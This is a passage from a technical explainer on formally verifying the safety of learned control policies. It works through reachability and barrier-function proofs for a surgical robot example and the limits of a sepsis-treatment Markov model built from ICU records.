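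Corsi and colleagues closed this gap for their two-dimensional world by checking every region that ε-ProVe had accepted with a conventional verifier. ε-ProVe took four to eight minutes per policy, and the verifier took between an hour and a half and just over two hours. They then switched on the shield only in the remaining regions. In a second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, they skipped the formal check to save time. Five policies that differed only in their random starting values spent between 1.3% and 61.7% of their steps in regions marked as potentially unsafe. Some of that spread must come from differences in the regions, but they also warn that the size of the unsafe regions need not match how often the shield intervenes.

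Fast methods can also miss part of the unsafe region. Marzari and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while ε-ProVe took 0.65 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe inputs. Whether the missed inputs matter depends on how often the aircraft encounters them.

### Weighting the regions by use

Once a verifier has divided the box into pieces, the analyst can add up their probabilities instead of their volumes. In the toy example, the unsafe share of the volume was between 25% and 50%, with an undecided strip between 1 and 1.5 mm from the rib. Suppose the tip spends 70% of its steps within 1 mm of the rib, where the property holds, 20% in the strip, and 10% farther out, where it fails. The probability of a violation per step is then between 10% and 30%, and splitting the strip further would narrow that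 range.

Boetius and colleagues automate this kind of calculation for a wide range of distributions. Their bounds hold with certainty rather than at a confidence level. In a test on ACAS Xu, their method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. However, the bounds are certain only for the distribution that the analyst enters, so if that distribution is a guess, the resulting probability is also a guess.

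Reliability engineers call the operating distribution an operational profile and usually estimate it from data. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) study classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. They divide the inputs into small cells, estimate how reliable the network is in each cell, and weight the results by the profile to get a probability of misclassification per input. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), the group argues that testing that ignores the profile may waste effort on failures that rarely occur in use.

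Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, extended the idea to an underwater vehicle that a learned policy steers into a docking cage. They divide the possible starting states into cells and estimate

probability of failure = Σ G(Cᵢ) × (1 − sᵢ),

where G(Cᵢ) is the probability that a mission starts in cell i, and sᵢ is the probability that a mission starting there is safe. To find sᵢ, they use reachability analysis to check whether any path from the cell, allowing for sensor errors, could hit the cage. The result refers to a whole mission, so there is no need to convert from steps to procedures. Over 500 starting states, the method gave a more pessimistic estimate than ordinary simulation, because it counts a start as unsafe if a collision is merely possible. The price is a complete model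 of the vehicle and its surroundings, which the group names as a limitation.

The experimenters in that study built the profile by starting the vehicle at random places in a tank. They compared successive estimates every 50 samples, and the differences shrank towards zero, which shows that more starts of the same kind would hardly alter the profile. It does not show that working missions start in the same places. A surgical team that built a profile from simulated operations would likewise need to find out whether it matched real ones.

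| Method | What it gives | What it needs to know about use | What to do if use changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, as in Marzari and colleagues | Unsafe share of the volume | Nothing | Nothing, since the share doesn't depend on use |
| Density bound, M × v | Upper limit on the probability of a violation per decision | The highest concentration of steps, M | Find the new M |
| Weighted verification, as in Boetius and colleagues | Upper and lower limits on the same probability | The whole distribution of inputs | Recalculate with the new distribution |
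| Weighted reachability, as in Dong and colleagues | Estimated probability of failure per mission | The distribution of starting states | Change the weights; repeat the analysis if the surroundings have changed too |

A small change in how a policy is used can make a small probability of unsafe behavior much larger. Suppose a policy breaks a property in 0.1% of its steps, and surgeons then begin to insert the arm through a different opening. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common as before, the new probability is at most 1%, by the same argument as for the density bound. But if we know only that 5% of the steps now occur in different situations, the probability could be as high as 5.1%, because all of those steps might fall in the unsafe region. A list of unsafe regions remains valid after such a change, so it is worth keeping along with the total.

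Retraining is harder to deal with. Marzari and colleagues point out in the survey that a policy's own actions help determine which states come next, so its input distribution isn't fixed. A retrained policy therefore has different unsafe regions and a different operating distribution, and the old weights may be wrong even if the patients and surgeons stay the same.

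## Does checking each decision show that the whole procedure is safe?

No, a policy can pass every check on its individual decisions and still hit bone, because harm can build up over several steps that each look acceptable.

Suppose the tip of an instrument is 1.0 mm from a rib. At each step, the policy can advance the tip by 0.5 mm, hold it still or retract it by 0.5 mm, while the patient's movement can bring the rib up to 0.2 mm closer. The safety property forbids advancing when the gap is less than 1 mm. A policy that advances when the gap is at least 1 mm and otherwise holds still satisfies this property in every state, and a step-wise verifier would prove it.

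At 1.0 mm the property allows an advance, so the policy advances. If the rib moves 0.2 mm closer at the same time, the gap shrinks to 0.3 mm. The policy then holds still, but the rib keeps moving 0.2 mm per step. The gap is 0.1 mm after the second step, and the third step ends in contact, even though every decision satisfied the property.

A better policy retreats whenever the gap is below 1 mm. An advance from 1.0 mm or more leaves a gap of at least 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 mm. A retreat adds 0.5 mm and loses at most 0.2 mm, so it always widens the gap. The tip therefore stays at least 0.3 mm from the rib, however long the operation lasts. This is a small closed-loop proof. Step-wise verification cannot distinguish the two policies, because both satisfy the property it checks.

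The proof depends on the rib moving no more than 0.2 mm per step. If the rib can move 0.6 mm per step, the first advance can end in contact. A different policy would only delay contact in the worst case, because the gap would shrink by 0.1 mm per step even under constant retreat.

A model can also be too pessimistic. The holding policy fails only because the rib in the model can keep moving closer at every step, without limit. If breathing moves the rib by at most 0.2 mm in total before it moves back, the holding policy also stays at least 0.3 mm away. Whether a network is safe therefore depends on the environment model.

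The same problem arose in research on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. A typical property of its networks is that they advise a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee must also include the dynamics, meaning how the aircraft move after each piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, observe that most verification work on the system had still examined only the networks. They rounded the aircraft's states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions. When the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found collisions that also occurred in the original system, without rounding.

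### Following every possible course of events

Reachability analysis automates the reasoning about the gap. Let R₀ be the set of permitted starting gaps and let π(d) be the change that the policy makes at gap d: −0.5 for an advance, 0 for holding still and +0.5 for a retreat. If w is the rib's movement, then

Rₜ₊₁ = {d + π(d) − w, for every d in Rₜ and every w from 0 to 0.2}.

Contact is possible as soon as one of these sets contains zero or a negative number.

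| Step | Possible gaps if the policy holds still below 1 mm | Possible gaps if it retreats below 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.9 to 1.5 |

The exact sets have complicated shapes for a real network and a realistic body, so a verifier computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one.

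Over-approximation can easily cause a false alarm. After two steps, the gap under the retreating policy is between 0.6 and 1.0 mm. The policy advances at 1.0 mm and retreats at every smaller gap in that range. A crude verifier might record only that the gap is at least 0.6 mm and that the policy may advance. It would then calculate a smallest next gap of 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1 mm, which means contact. But the policy never advances at 0.6 mm, so this case cannot occur. Checking the 1.0 mm gap separately from the smaller gaps removes the false alarm.

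*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains why such errors grow. In a closed loop, the network's output affects its next input, so any excess in one calculated set enters the calculation of the next. Enclosing these sets in simple shapes can make the growth much worse. If a system rotates a square region of states by 45 degrees at every step without changing its size, a verifier that uses upright boxes has to enclose the rotated square in a box about 1.41 times as wide, then rotate that box at the next step. After ten steps, the calculated region is 32 times as wide as the true one. This is called the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues identify it as a major weakness of early closed-loop tools for neural networks. Later tools reduce it by approximating the network with polynomials, which preserve more of the relation between input and output.

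An analyst can also calculate backwards from contact. With the holding policy, a gap of 0.2 mm or less can lead to contact in one step, and a gap of 0.4 mm or less within two. Further steps eventually cover every gap, so no starting position is safe indefinitely. A forward calculation tests one set of starting positions, while a backward calculation finds all the positions from which harm is possible. Knowing these positions would help a surgeon decide when to hand over control.

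### Proofs without a time limit

The table covers only three steps, but a few more calculations extend the result to any number of steps. After step 3, the retreating policy's gap is between 0.3 and 1.5 mm, if we include the values between the two ranges. From any gap below 1.0 mm in this interval, a retreat leads to a gap between 0.6 and 1.5 mm. From any other gap in the interval, an advance leads to a gap between 0.3 and 1.0 mm. The gap therefore stays within the interval at every later step.

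In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) automated this reasoning. Their method calculates one set of states after another until the latest lies inside the union of the earlier ones. If none of the sets contains a harmful state, the policy is safe in the model forever. The environment may include disturbances, as long as the analyst specifies their range.

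The choice of shape can determine whether the proof succeeds. In one test problem, a car follows another at a safe distance. With rectangles, which bound each variable separately, the calculation wrongly indicated that the cars could collide. Octagons kept track of the distance between the cars, but they also bounded the cars' positions on the road. Those positions increase forever, so no set ever fell inside the earlier ones. The proof succeeded with a hand-designed shape that tracked the distance and left out the absolute positions.

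With a limit of 300 seconds per network, the method proved 20 of 22 car-following policies safe. When the sensor readings could be wrong by up to 0.05 in distance and speed, the number fell to five. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the policies remained safe. The result doesn't quite establish this, because a failed proof is inconclusive and some of the other 17 may be safe. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method proved three of six networks safe, or four when the model used shorter time steps.

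As a shortcut, they also analysed each network alone to find the ranges of readings in which it could choose each action, then combined those ranges with the dynamics. This failed for every network, either by raising an alarm or by running out of time. Analysing a network by itself, even over all its inputs, may lose too much detail to support a closed-loop proof.

### When the robot does not do what the policy chose

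These calculations assume that the robot carries out each move correctly. Suppose instead that a fault makes it perform a move twice with probability 0.2. From 1.0 mm, a double advance ends in contact if the rib moves at all. Even the retreating policy then has a 20% risk of contact at its first step, so the claim that it "never touches bone" is false.

An analyst can still limit the probability of contact. If the first advance happens only once, the policy retreats at the second step. In the worst case, the rib has stayed still and the retreat also happens only once, so the gap is back at 1.0 mm and the policy advances again. The largest possible probability of contact within three steps is therefore

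0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32.8%.

The model gives a probability for the fault, so this calculation weights each outcome by its probability. For the rib, the model gives only a maximum movement, so the calculation assumes the most harmful movement within that limit.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies a similar method to learned controllers with unreliable actuators. The method, MOSAIC, groups the infinitely many states into boxes and divides each box into parts where the network chooses the same action. It then follows each part through the environment model, with and without a fault. Different parts of a box can carry different risks, so the method uses the highest as an upper limit on the probability of failure for every state in the box. Splitting the riskier boxes can lower the limit.

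The limit is guaranteed rather than estimated statistically, but only for the given model. Bacci and Parker assume that the environment is known and that faults are the only source of randomness. An engineer might measure a motor's fault rate on a test bench, but analysts usually have to estimate the probabilities of a drug's effects from patient records.

The group tested MOSAIC on a pendulum with two state variables and a pole on a cart with four. Each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. The analysis covered seven steps, which for the pendulum took about 50 minutes and produced up to 225,000 abstract states. In a tissue retraction that moves 0.5 mm per step, seven steps would cover 3.5 mm.

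### Barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the sequence of sets with a single condition. Much of the literature, including the surgical study below, reverses the signs used earlier, so the function b is positive or zero in the safe region and negative in every harmful state.

For the retreating policy, b(d) = d − 0.3 works. The policy advances only when the gap is at least 1.0 mm, which leaves at least 0.3 mm, and a retreat always widens the gap. So if b starts at zero or above, it is still at zero or above after one step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the proof has no time limit. The analyst needs to know only the largest possible movement of the rib, not how likely each movement is. But the condition must hold at every gap in the safe region, including gaps that never occurred in training.

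A robot's motion is continuous, so its barrier condition limits a rate of change:

db/dt ≥ −γb,

where γ is a positive constant. If b is the gap and γ is 5 per second, the tip may approach at up to 50 mm per second from 10 mm away, but at no more than 5 mm per second from 1 mm away. The permitted speed falls to zero along with the gap. Under this condition the gap can shrink exponentially, but it never becomes negative.

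A shield can also use the condition, replacing any move that would violate it with the closest move that doesn't. The function is then called a control barrier function, and every safe state must have at least one move that satisfies the condition.

Finding a suitable function is difficult for anything more complicated than a gap. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the function, but Manganaris and colleagues warn that the result may be invalid. The network may be unable to represent a correct function, or training may enforce the condition only at the states it sampled. A verifier then has to check the second network too.

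### A safety controller for surgical policies

*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies control barrier functions to surgical robots. In its framework, the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, any policy can propose a move, and if the move is unsafe, a safety controller alters it as little as possible. Because of this controller, nobody has to verify the policy itself.

The controller needs to predict how the instrument will respond. The group trained a small network for this purpose on 100 simulated demonstrations per task. The network is a neural ordinary differential equation, which means that it predicts the rate at which the state is changing instead of the next state. The state s is the position and orientation of the instrument's tip, and the model has the form

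ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a + ε,

where a is the robot's action, f and g come from the network, and ε is the error of the prediction. The actual error at any moment is unknown, so the controller allows for the worst error up to a limit E. In one dimension, with the gap as the barrier function, the condition becomes

predicted approach speed + E ≤ γ × gap.

With γ at 5 per second and E at 2 mm per second, a tip 1 mm away may approach at a predicted speed of up to 3 mm per second, instead of 5. Below 0.4 mm, the predicted motion must be a retreat. To allow for errors in the measured position, the condition must also hold for every state within a separate limit of the measured one.

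Hu and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on four tasks: reaching a needle, picking one up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. A sphere or a cylinder marked a forbidden zone. Three kinds of policy proposed the moves. One came from reinforcement learning with demonstrations, another imitated demonstrations directly, and the third was a conventional controller that followed a path. Each combination of task, zone and policy had 60 runs. The published collision rates correspond to roughly these counts:

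| Source of the proposed moves | Runs with a collision, without the safety controller | Runs with a collision, with the safety controller | Task and zone combinations without any collision, with the safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 332 of 480 | 0 of 480 | 8 of 8 |
| Imitation | 417 of 480 | 33 of 480 | 1 of 8 |
| Path following | 418 of 480 | 15 of 480 | 6 of 8 |

The controller prevents most collisions, but it sometimes interferes with the task. The imitation policy picked up the needle in 99% of runs when collisions didn't matter, but with the controller it did so without a collision in only 12%.

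The 48 remaining collisions are hard to reconcile with the word "guaranteed". The paper's theorem states that a robot that starts safely will stay safe, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed in those runs. The paper doesn't trace the cause. The theorem treats time as continuous, but the controller chooses a new action only at intervals. The theorem also assumes that an acceptable action always exists, but the controller has to satisfy several constraints at once. The paper cites positive average safety margins as confirmation that the system respected the boundaries, but an average can be positive even if some runs cross them.

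The weakest assumption is probably the limit on the model's error, E. Hu and colleagues set E to the largest error they observed while a policy was running, but a larger error could occur in a state those runs never reached. To reduce this risk, a second barrier function keeps the robot within a fixed distance of the demonstrated states, where the model should be accurate. Hu and colleagues then assert in the proof that the error stays below E throughout that region, but closeness alone doesn't imply this. The proof would also need a limit on how fast the error can change from one state to the next, which the paper doesn't give.

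The paper's measurements suggest that this concern matters in practice. When the safety controller was active, the largest prediction error increased in all eight combinations for the imitation policy and in six of eight for reinforcement learning. In one case it was 11 times as large. This may be because avoiding the forbidden zone takes the robot away from the demonstrated paths. The published algorithm calculates the error limits before the safety controller takes over, so limits based on the unmodified policy's runs could be far too low. Model error cannot explain all the collisions, though, since the path follower had much larger errors than the imitation policy but fewer collisions. A monitor could compare predicted and actual motion during use and stop the robot when the error exceeds E.

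Even a correct error limit would cover only the instrument's motion. The model doesn't include tissue, and the forbidden zones stay fixed at positions given to the controller in advance. In the rib example, ε would account for the instrument advancing 0.55 mm instead of 0.5 mm, but not for the rib moving 0.2 mm. The group plans to detect forbidden zones from camera images.

The group also tested the system on hardware, transferring the learned model and the reinforcement learning policy to a da Vinci Research Kit without modification. They placed virtual spheres and cylinders between the instrument and its target, and compared the policy with and without the controller over ten trials. The instrument entered the forbidden zone every time without the controller and never with it. They also demonstrated suturing on a training board and a cutting motion on an artificial lung, where the controller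 steered the instrument around a sphere that represented blood vessels. Ten trials are too few to reveal an occasional failure like those in the simulation, and none of the experiments involved living tissue.

### How large a system, and for how long

Closed-loop methods remain much less developed than step-wise ones. Only three entries in the comparison table of the survey by Marzari and colleagues analyse more than one step. There is also no standard benchmark for closed-loop methods, so claims about them are hard to compare. Marzari and colleagues identify scalability as the main obstacle, because the number of ways a procedure can unfold grows quickly with its length. Rare failures over long periods are particularly difficult, because worst-case methods may exaggerate them so much that the result is useless.

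The number of state variables is just as restrictive. One established form of reachability analysis treats the disturbance as an opponent who always makes the most harmful move, and solves the resulting game on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points. The position and orientation of a surgical instrument take six variables, which need a trillion points even without modeling any tissue. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but the approximation then needs its own proof.

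According to Manganaris and colleagues, most demonstrations of methods that calculate sets step by step use small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars, with accurate models that include no randomness. Many of the tools also accept only fairly simple networks. Current verifiers can do little with two kinds of model that robot policies increasingly use: transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

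A safety controller avoids this last limit because it never examines the policy's network, so the surgical study could use a diffusion model as its imitation policy. But as Marzari and colleagues point out, such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it. For the surgical controller, the model of the instrument and its error limit must be verified, and a real operation would also require verifying a model of how the patient's tissue moves.

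## What does an exact probability mean when the patient model comes from data?

It means that the calculation is exact for the patient model, but any error in the model's estimated probabilities carries over into the result.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Nobody can describe a patient with sepsis by equations the way an engineer can describe a robot arm by equations of motion, so researchers count what happened to earlier patients and use the proportions as probabilities. The sepsis study by Gross, the source of the toy model in the first section, analyses a policy in a patient model built this way.

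### From hospital records to a Markov chain

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas presented the model in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) as a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms. They warn against using it to draw conclusions about medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

Choudhary and colleagues started with about 17,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and described the patient in each block by 47 features, including age, vital signs, blood tests and recent treatment. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks, and each group became a state. The model has 716 states, of which 713 represent clinical conditions and three only mark survival, death and the end of an episode.

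In each block, the policy chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. This gives 25 possible dose combinations. The policy controls no other treatment.

If C(s, a) is the number of times that doctors gave dose a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that the patient was next in state s′, then the estimated probability is

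P(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a).

Many doses were given too rarely in a given state to estimate their effects reliably. Choudhary and colleagues admit a dose only if it occurred more than 20 times in that state. If a policy chooses any other dose, the model substitutes a random choice among the admitted doses. A policy that chooses a dose doctors almost never gave therefore gets the average result of the admitted doses. In a state with only one admitted dose, all 25 doses have identical outcomes in the model.

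Gross's tool, COOL-MC, combines the policy and the model into a Markov chain. It starts from the mix of patients at admission. For each state it reaches, it gives the network that state's 47 average values to get a dose, then follows every transition possible under that dose. The resulting chain has 717 states, including one added for admission, and 35,045 transitions.

Storm, a program for probabilistic model checking, calculates the outcome. Let x(s) be the probability that a patient now in state s eventually survives. Then x is 1 for survival, 0 for death, and for every other state

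x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × x(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose that after each block a patient has a 50% chance of staying in the same state, a 40% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of dying. Then x = 0.5x + 0.4, so x = 0.8. One equation covers stays of every length, and the full chain needs one equation per state. To find the best survival that any policy could achieve, the checker uses the dose with the highest value in each state. For the worst, it uses the lowest.

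### What the checker found

The best possible survival in the model is 87.51% and the worst is 63.3%. The trained policy reaches 87.51%, the same as the best.

That agreement largely follows from how the network was trained. Gross first had the checker compute an optimal policy, then trained the network to copy it. During a second round of training, by reinforcement learning, a shield replaced any dose that was not optimal with a randomly chosen optimal one. The result confirms that the network copied the checker's answers without a serious mistake, but it is not independent evidence that the treatment is good.

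The model also understates the worst case. In it, a policy that doses at random saves 78% of patients, the same share as the policy estimated from the doctors' decisions. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the model simulates only reasonable treatments, because the records contain few poor decisions and the team removed rare doses. If doctors avoided a dose because it was dangerous, the model omits that danger, so calculations on the model can't reveal it.

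Gross also used temporal logic to ask about whole courses of treatment. Under the trained policy, 54.1% of patients receive the maximum level of fluid without vasopressors at some point, and 10.3% receive the maximum of both. About 21.6% survive without ever receiving either of these combinations. Other queries give limits for every policy that chooses among the doses in the model. Under any such policy, for example, at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state in the lowest quarter for blood pressure. Gross calls this unavoidable, but the figure includes patients who already had low blood pressure when they arrived.

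Gross shuffled the values of one network input at a time between states and recorded how much the policy's choices changed. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Removing that input also reduced survival more than removing any other. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

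This behavior does no harm in the model, because each state has one fixed value for recent fluid, which always accompanies the same clinical condition. A network that only has to distinguish 713 conditions can rely on whichever feature separates them best. In a hospital with different treatment practices, the same amount of fluid may accompany a different condition, and the policy could then choose badly. The survival figure of 87.51% does not measure this risk.

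The calculation also covers only the doses the network chooses at each state's average values. A real patient's 47 values will lie between those averages. Gross hopes the network will generalise to such patients, but the Markov chain doesn't include the doses the network would choose for them.

### How uncertain a count is

Suppose that 10 of 100 patients in a certain state died after receiving a certain dose. The model records a 10% probability of death, and the model checker uses that number. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true probability runs from about 5% to 18%. If two of 20 patients had died, the model checker would still use 10%, but the interval would run from about 1% to 32%.

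Many combinations of state and dose in the benchmark have small counts. With an average of 13.27 blocks per patient, 17,000 patients provide about 226,000 blocks. Spread evenly over the model's 17,900 combinations, that would be about 13 blocks each. The real spread is uneven, so some combinations pass the threshold of 20 but many don't.

A transition that never occurred in the records has a probability of exactly zero in the model. Yet a complication that has not occurred in 20 cases could still have a true probability as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, faced this problem when they used Storm on graphs built from recorded runs, with simulated insulin dosing as one of their tests. Because the graph may lack critical transitions, they don't treat the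 absence of violations as proof of safety, though they do accept a violation as proof that a policy is unsafe. When they find no violation, they start new simulated runs from risky states and steer them towards situations that the data cover poorly, which a hospital cannot do with patients.

### How small errors add up

The usual measure of error for a whole set of transition probabilities is the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 for surviving, staying and dying, and the true values are 0.39, 0.50 and 0.11, the distance is 0.01. The model's probability for any event differs from the true probability by at most this distance.

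Suppose that the error is at most 0.01 in every state. Imagine following one patient in the model and one in reality, both starting in the same state. It is possible to pair their random outcomes so that the two patients move to the same next state with a probability of at least 99%. At each step, then, at most another 1% of pairs separate. After ten steps, at most 10% have separated, and the rest have identical histories. The survival probabilities can therefore differ by at most 0.10:

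0.8751 − 0.10 ≤ true survival ≤ 0.8751 + 0.10.

With an error of 0.01 per step, the policy's true survival rate could be anywhere from about 77.5% to 97.5%. In the records, 77% of patients survived, so this error could remove almost all of the policy's apparent advantage over the doctors.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prove the general rule that an error of α per step grows to at most αt after t steps. The bound is slightly loose because a pair that has already separated cannot separate again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, account for this and get 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is 0.096 for ten steps at α = 0.01.

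In a medical version of their worst-case example, the model predicts that a patient will stay stable indefinitely, but the patient actually has a 1% chance of irreversible decline at each step. After ten steps, 9.6% of such patients have declined, although the model predicted none. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that improvement has to come from how researchers train the simulator, because a sharper proof would not help.

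Ten steps is realistic here because the optimal policy that Choudhary and colleagues computed takes 10.99 steps on average. The same pairing argument works with an average length and gives a limit of 0.11. The argument assumes that the model has the right mix of patients at admission.

An error of 0.01 is optimistic, though. With 100 cases and a true probability of 10%, the standard error of a single estimate is 0.03. With an error of 0.03 at each of ten steps, survival could be as low as 57.5%. Goodall and Belardinelli also give a number of cases sufficient to guarantee a chosen error. This number grows with the number of states and with the inverse square of the error. For 716 states and an error of 0.01, it is millions of cases for each combination of state and dose, far more than the 226,000 blocks in the whole dataset.

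These limits describe the worst case, in which every error shifts survival in the same direction. Chance errors in the counts usually shift it in different directions and partly cancel. But the cancelling depends on choosing the policy independently of the errors, and an optimal policy is computed from the same counts.

### Optimising over lucky counts

Suppose that, in some state, each of five doses leads to a bad outcome 10% of the time. If the records contain six cases of each dose, there is a 98% chance that at least one dose has no recorded bad outcomes. An optimiser will choose that dose and treat its risk as zero. With 21 cases of each, the chance that at least one dose has no recorded bad outcomes is still 44%.

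Choudhary and colleagues seem to have observed this effect. An earlier version of the sepsis model, by other researchers, allowed doses that occurred more than five times. When Choudhary and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark with that threshold, the best possible survival rose to 96%.

| Policy | Survival, threshold of 20 | Average steps, threshold of 20 | Survival, threshold of 5 | Average steps, threshold of 5 |
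|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 9.45 | 74% | 12.6 |
| Estimated from doctors' decisions | 78% | 9.22 | 77% | 9.8 |
| Optimal in the model | 88% | 10.99 | 96% | 24.8 |

A model checker would calculate either optimum exactly. Choudhary and colleagues consider 96% unreasonably high and suspect that the policy exploits rare doses that happened to turn out well. When they removed admitted doses at random, the results varied more with the lower threshold, which supports their explanation.

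Raising the threshold to 20 reduces the effect but probably doesn't eliminate it, so the 87.51% figure is more likely to be too high than too low. A common test is to build a second model from patients whose data weren't used to choose the policy, and to evaluate the policy on that model. Choudhary and colleagues didn't do this, because a benchmark only needs to be a fixed target for algorithms, but the test would be needed to support a claim about patients.

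### Errors that more records would not remove

With more patients, the counts would be more accurate and fewer doses would look good by chance. Other errors would stay the same size no matter how many similar records researchers added.

The first comes from unrecorded reasons for treatment. Suppose a state contains 500 mild and 500 severe cases, and doctors can see the difference at the bedside but the database doesn't record it. A high dose reduces the risk of death from 10% to 8% in mild cases and from 40% to 32% in severe ones. Doctors give the high dose to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

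| | Patients | Deaths | Recorded death rate | Death rate if everyone received this dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 100 mild, 400 severe | 136 | 27.2% | 20% |
| Low dose | 400 mild, 100 severe | 80 | 16% | 25% |

The high dose is better for every patient, yet it has the worse record because doctors gave it to sicker people, a problem called confounding. A policy optimised on these counts would choose the low dose, and its predicted death rate would be 16% when the true rate would be 25%. Data from a million patients would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Neither Gross nor Choudhary and colleagues list confounding among their limitations, although it could affect any sepsis model built from treatment records.

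Clustering discards detail that the database contains. Gross acknowledges that using 716 states loses clinical information compared with the continuous measurements. Patients in the same cluster get the same dose and the same predicted risk, even if one has a 5% risk of death and another 25%. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the clustering from 30 random starting points and found no significant difference in the resulting models. This rules out one source of instability, but each model still merges different patients into a single state.

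The Markov assumption, which ignores a patient's history, causes a related error. Suppose half the patients in a cluster are improving and have a 5% risk of death, while the other half are getting worse and have a 25% risk. The average risk in the records is 15%. If a new policy changes which patients reach this cluster so that 80% are getting worse, the true risk rises to 21%, but the model still uses 15%.

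Comparing the model with past results is a poor test for this error. A model built purely by counting reproduces the average survival of its own patients under the doctors' policy, whether or not history matters, because the numbers entering and leaving each state have to balance. Survival is 78% in the benchmark and 77% in the records. Average length differs much more, at 9.22 steps in the benchmark and 13.27 in the records, perhaps because Choudhary and colleagues removed rare doses and some states.

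Previous doses matter too. Choudhary and colleagues note that doctors should change vasopressors gradually, since sudden changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. A policy based only on the current state may jump between dose levels. Gross suggests adding relevant history to the state. This would reduce the error, but it would also create more states with fewer cases in each. The dataset averages about 315 blocks per state. Splitting every state into ten would leave about 32 blocks in each, which would be further divided among the doses.

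Finally, medical care has changed since 2012. International experts published a new definition of sepsis in 2016, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign revised its treatment guidelines in 2021. Both sepsis papers warn that changes in standards of care may make their results less relevant. More records from 2001 to 2012 would only describe the old care more precisely. Recent records would help, but there would be fewer of them at first.

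### Intervals instead of single probabilities

One fix is to replace each estimated probability with an interval. This gives an interval Markov model, the most common form of robust Markov model, in which the analyst specifies a set of possible probabilities for each transition.

In the toy model from the first section, always giving treatment A carried a risk of death of 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Suppose the data support only a range for each number, 0.65 to 0.75 for the first and 0.15 to 0.25 for the second. The risk then lies between 0.65 × 0.15 = 9.75% and 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75%.

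If a state has several possible successors, their probabilities still have to add up to 1. To find the highest risk, the checker first gives each successor the lowest probability in its interval. It then distributes what is left, starting with the most dangerous successor and filling each interval before moving to the next. Suppose that three successors have death risks of 40%, 15% and 5%, with intervals of 0.05–0.15, 0.2–0.4 and 0.5–0.7. The lower ends add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25. The most dangerous successor takes 0.10 of this and the middle one takes 0.15. The highest risk is therefore

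0.15 × 40% + 0.35 × 15% + 0.50 × 5% = 13.75%.

Starting with the safest successor instead gives the lowest risk, 9.25%. The checker repeats this calculation for every state until the values settle.

Intervals also guard against doses that look safe only because few cases were recorded. If a dose had no bad outcomes in six cases, the 95% interval for its risk runs from 0 to 46%. A robust policy chooses the dose with the best worst case, so it would usually choose one with more recorded cases. The analyst would not need to set a minimum number of cases, such as 5 or 20.

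The intervals must be wide enough to cover all the true transition probabilities at once. If each of the 35,045 transitions in Gross's chain had its own 95% interval, about 1,750 of those intervals could be expected to miss the true value. The calculation also allows every transition to take its most harmful value at the same time, so the final range may be too wide to be useful. Transitions that never occurred in the data remain impossible in the model unless the analyst gives them an upper limit above zero.

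An interval based on counts covers only the error due to limited data. In the confounding example, 80 deaths among 500 patients who received the low dose give a 95% interval of about 13% to 20%. The true risk of giving everyone that dose is 25%, and more records of the same kind would narrow the interval around 16%. An analyst can widen the interval to allow for confounding, merged patients or newer methods of care, but the counts don't show how much to widen it. Choosing the width requires clinical knowledge or a randomized trial.

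## What does a stated confidence level cover?

A stated confidence level covers the chance that the policy happened to do better in the sampled runs than it usually does. If the runs did not resemble real use, or if someone picked the policy because it did well in them, the true risk can be far above the stated bound at any confidence level.

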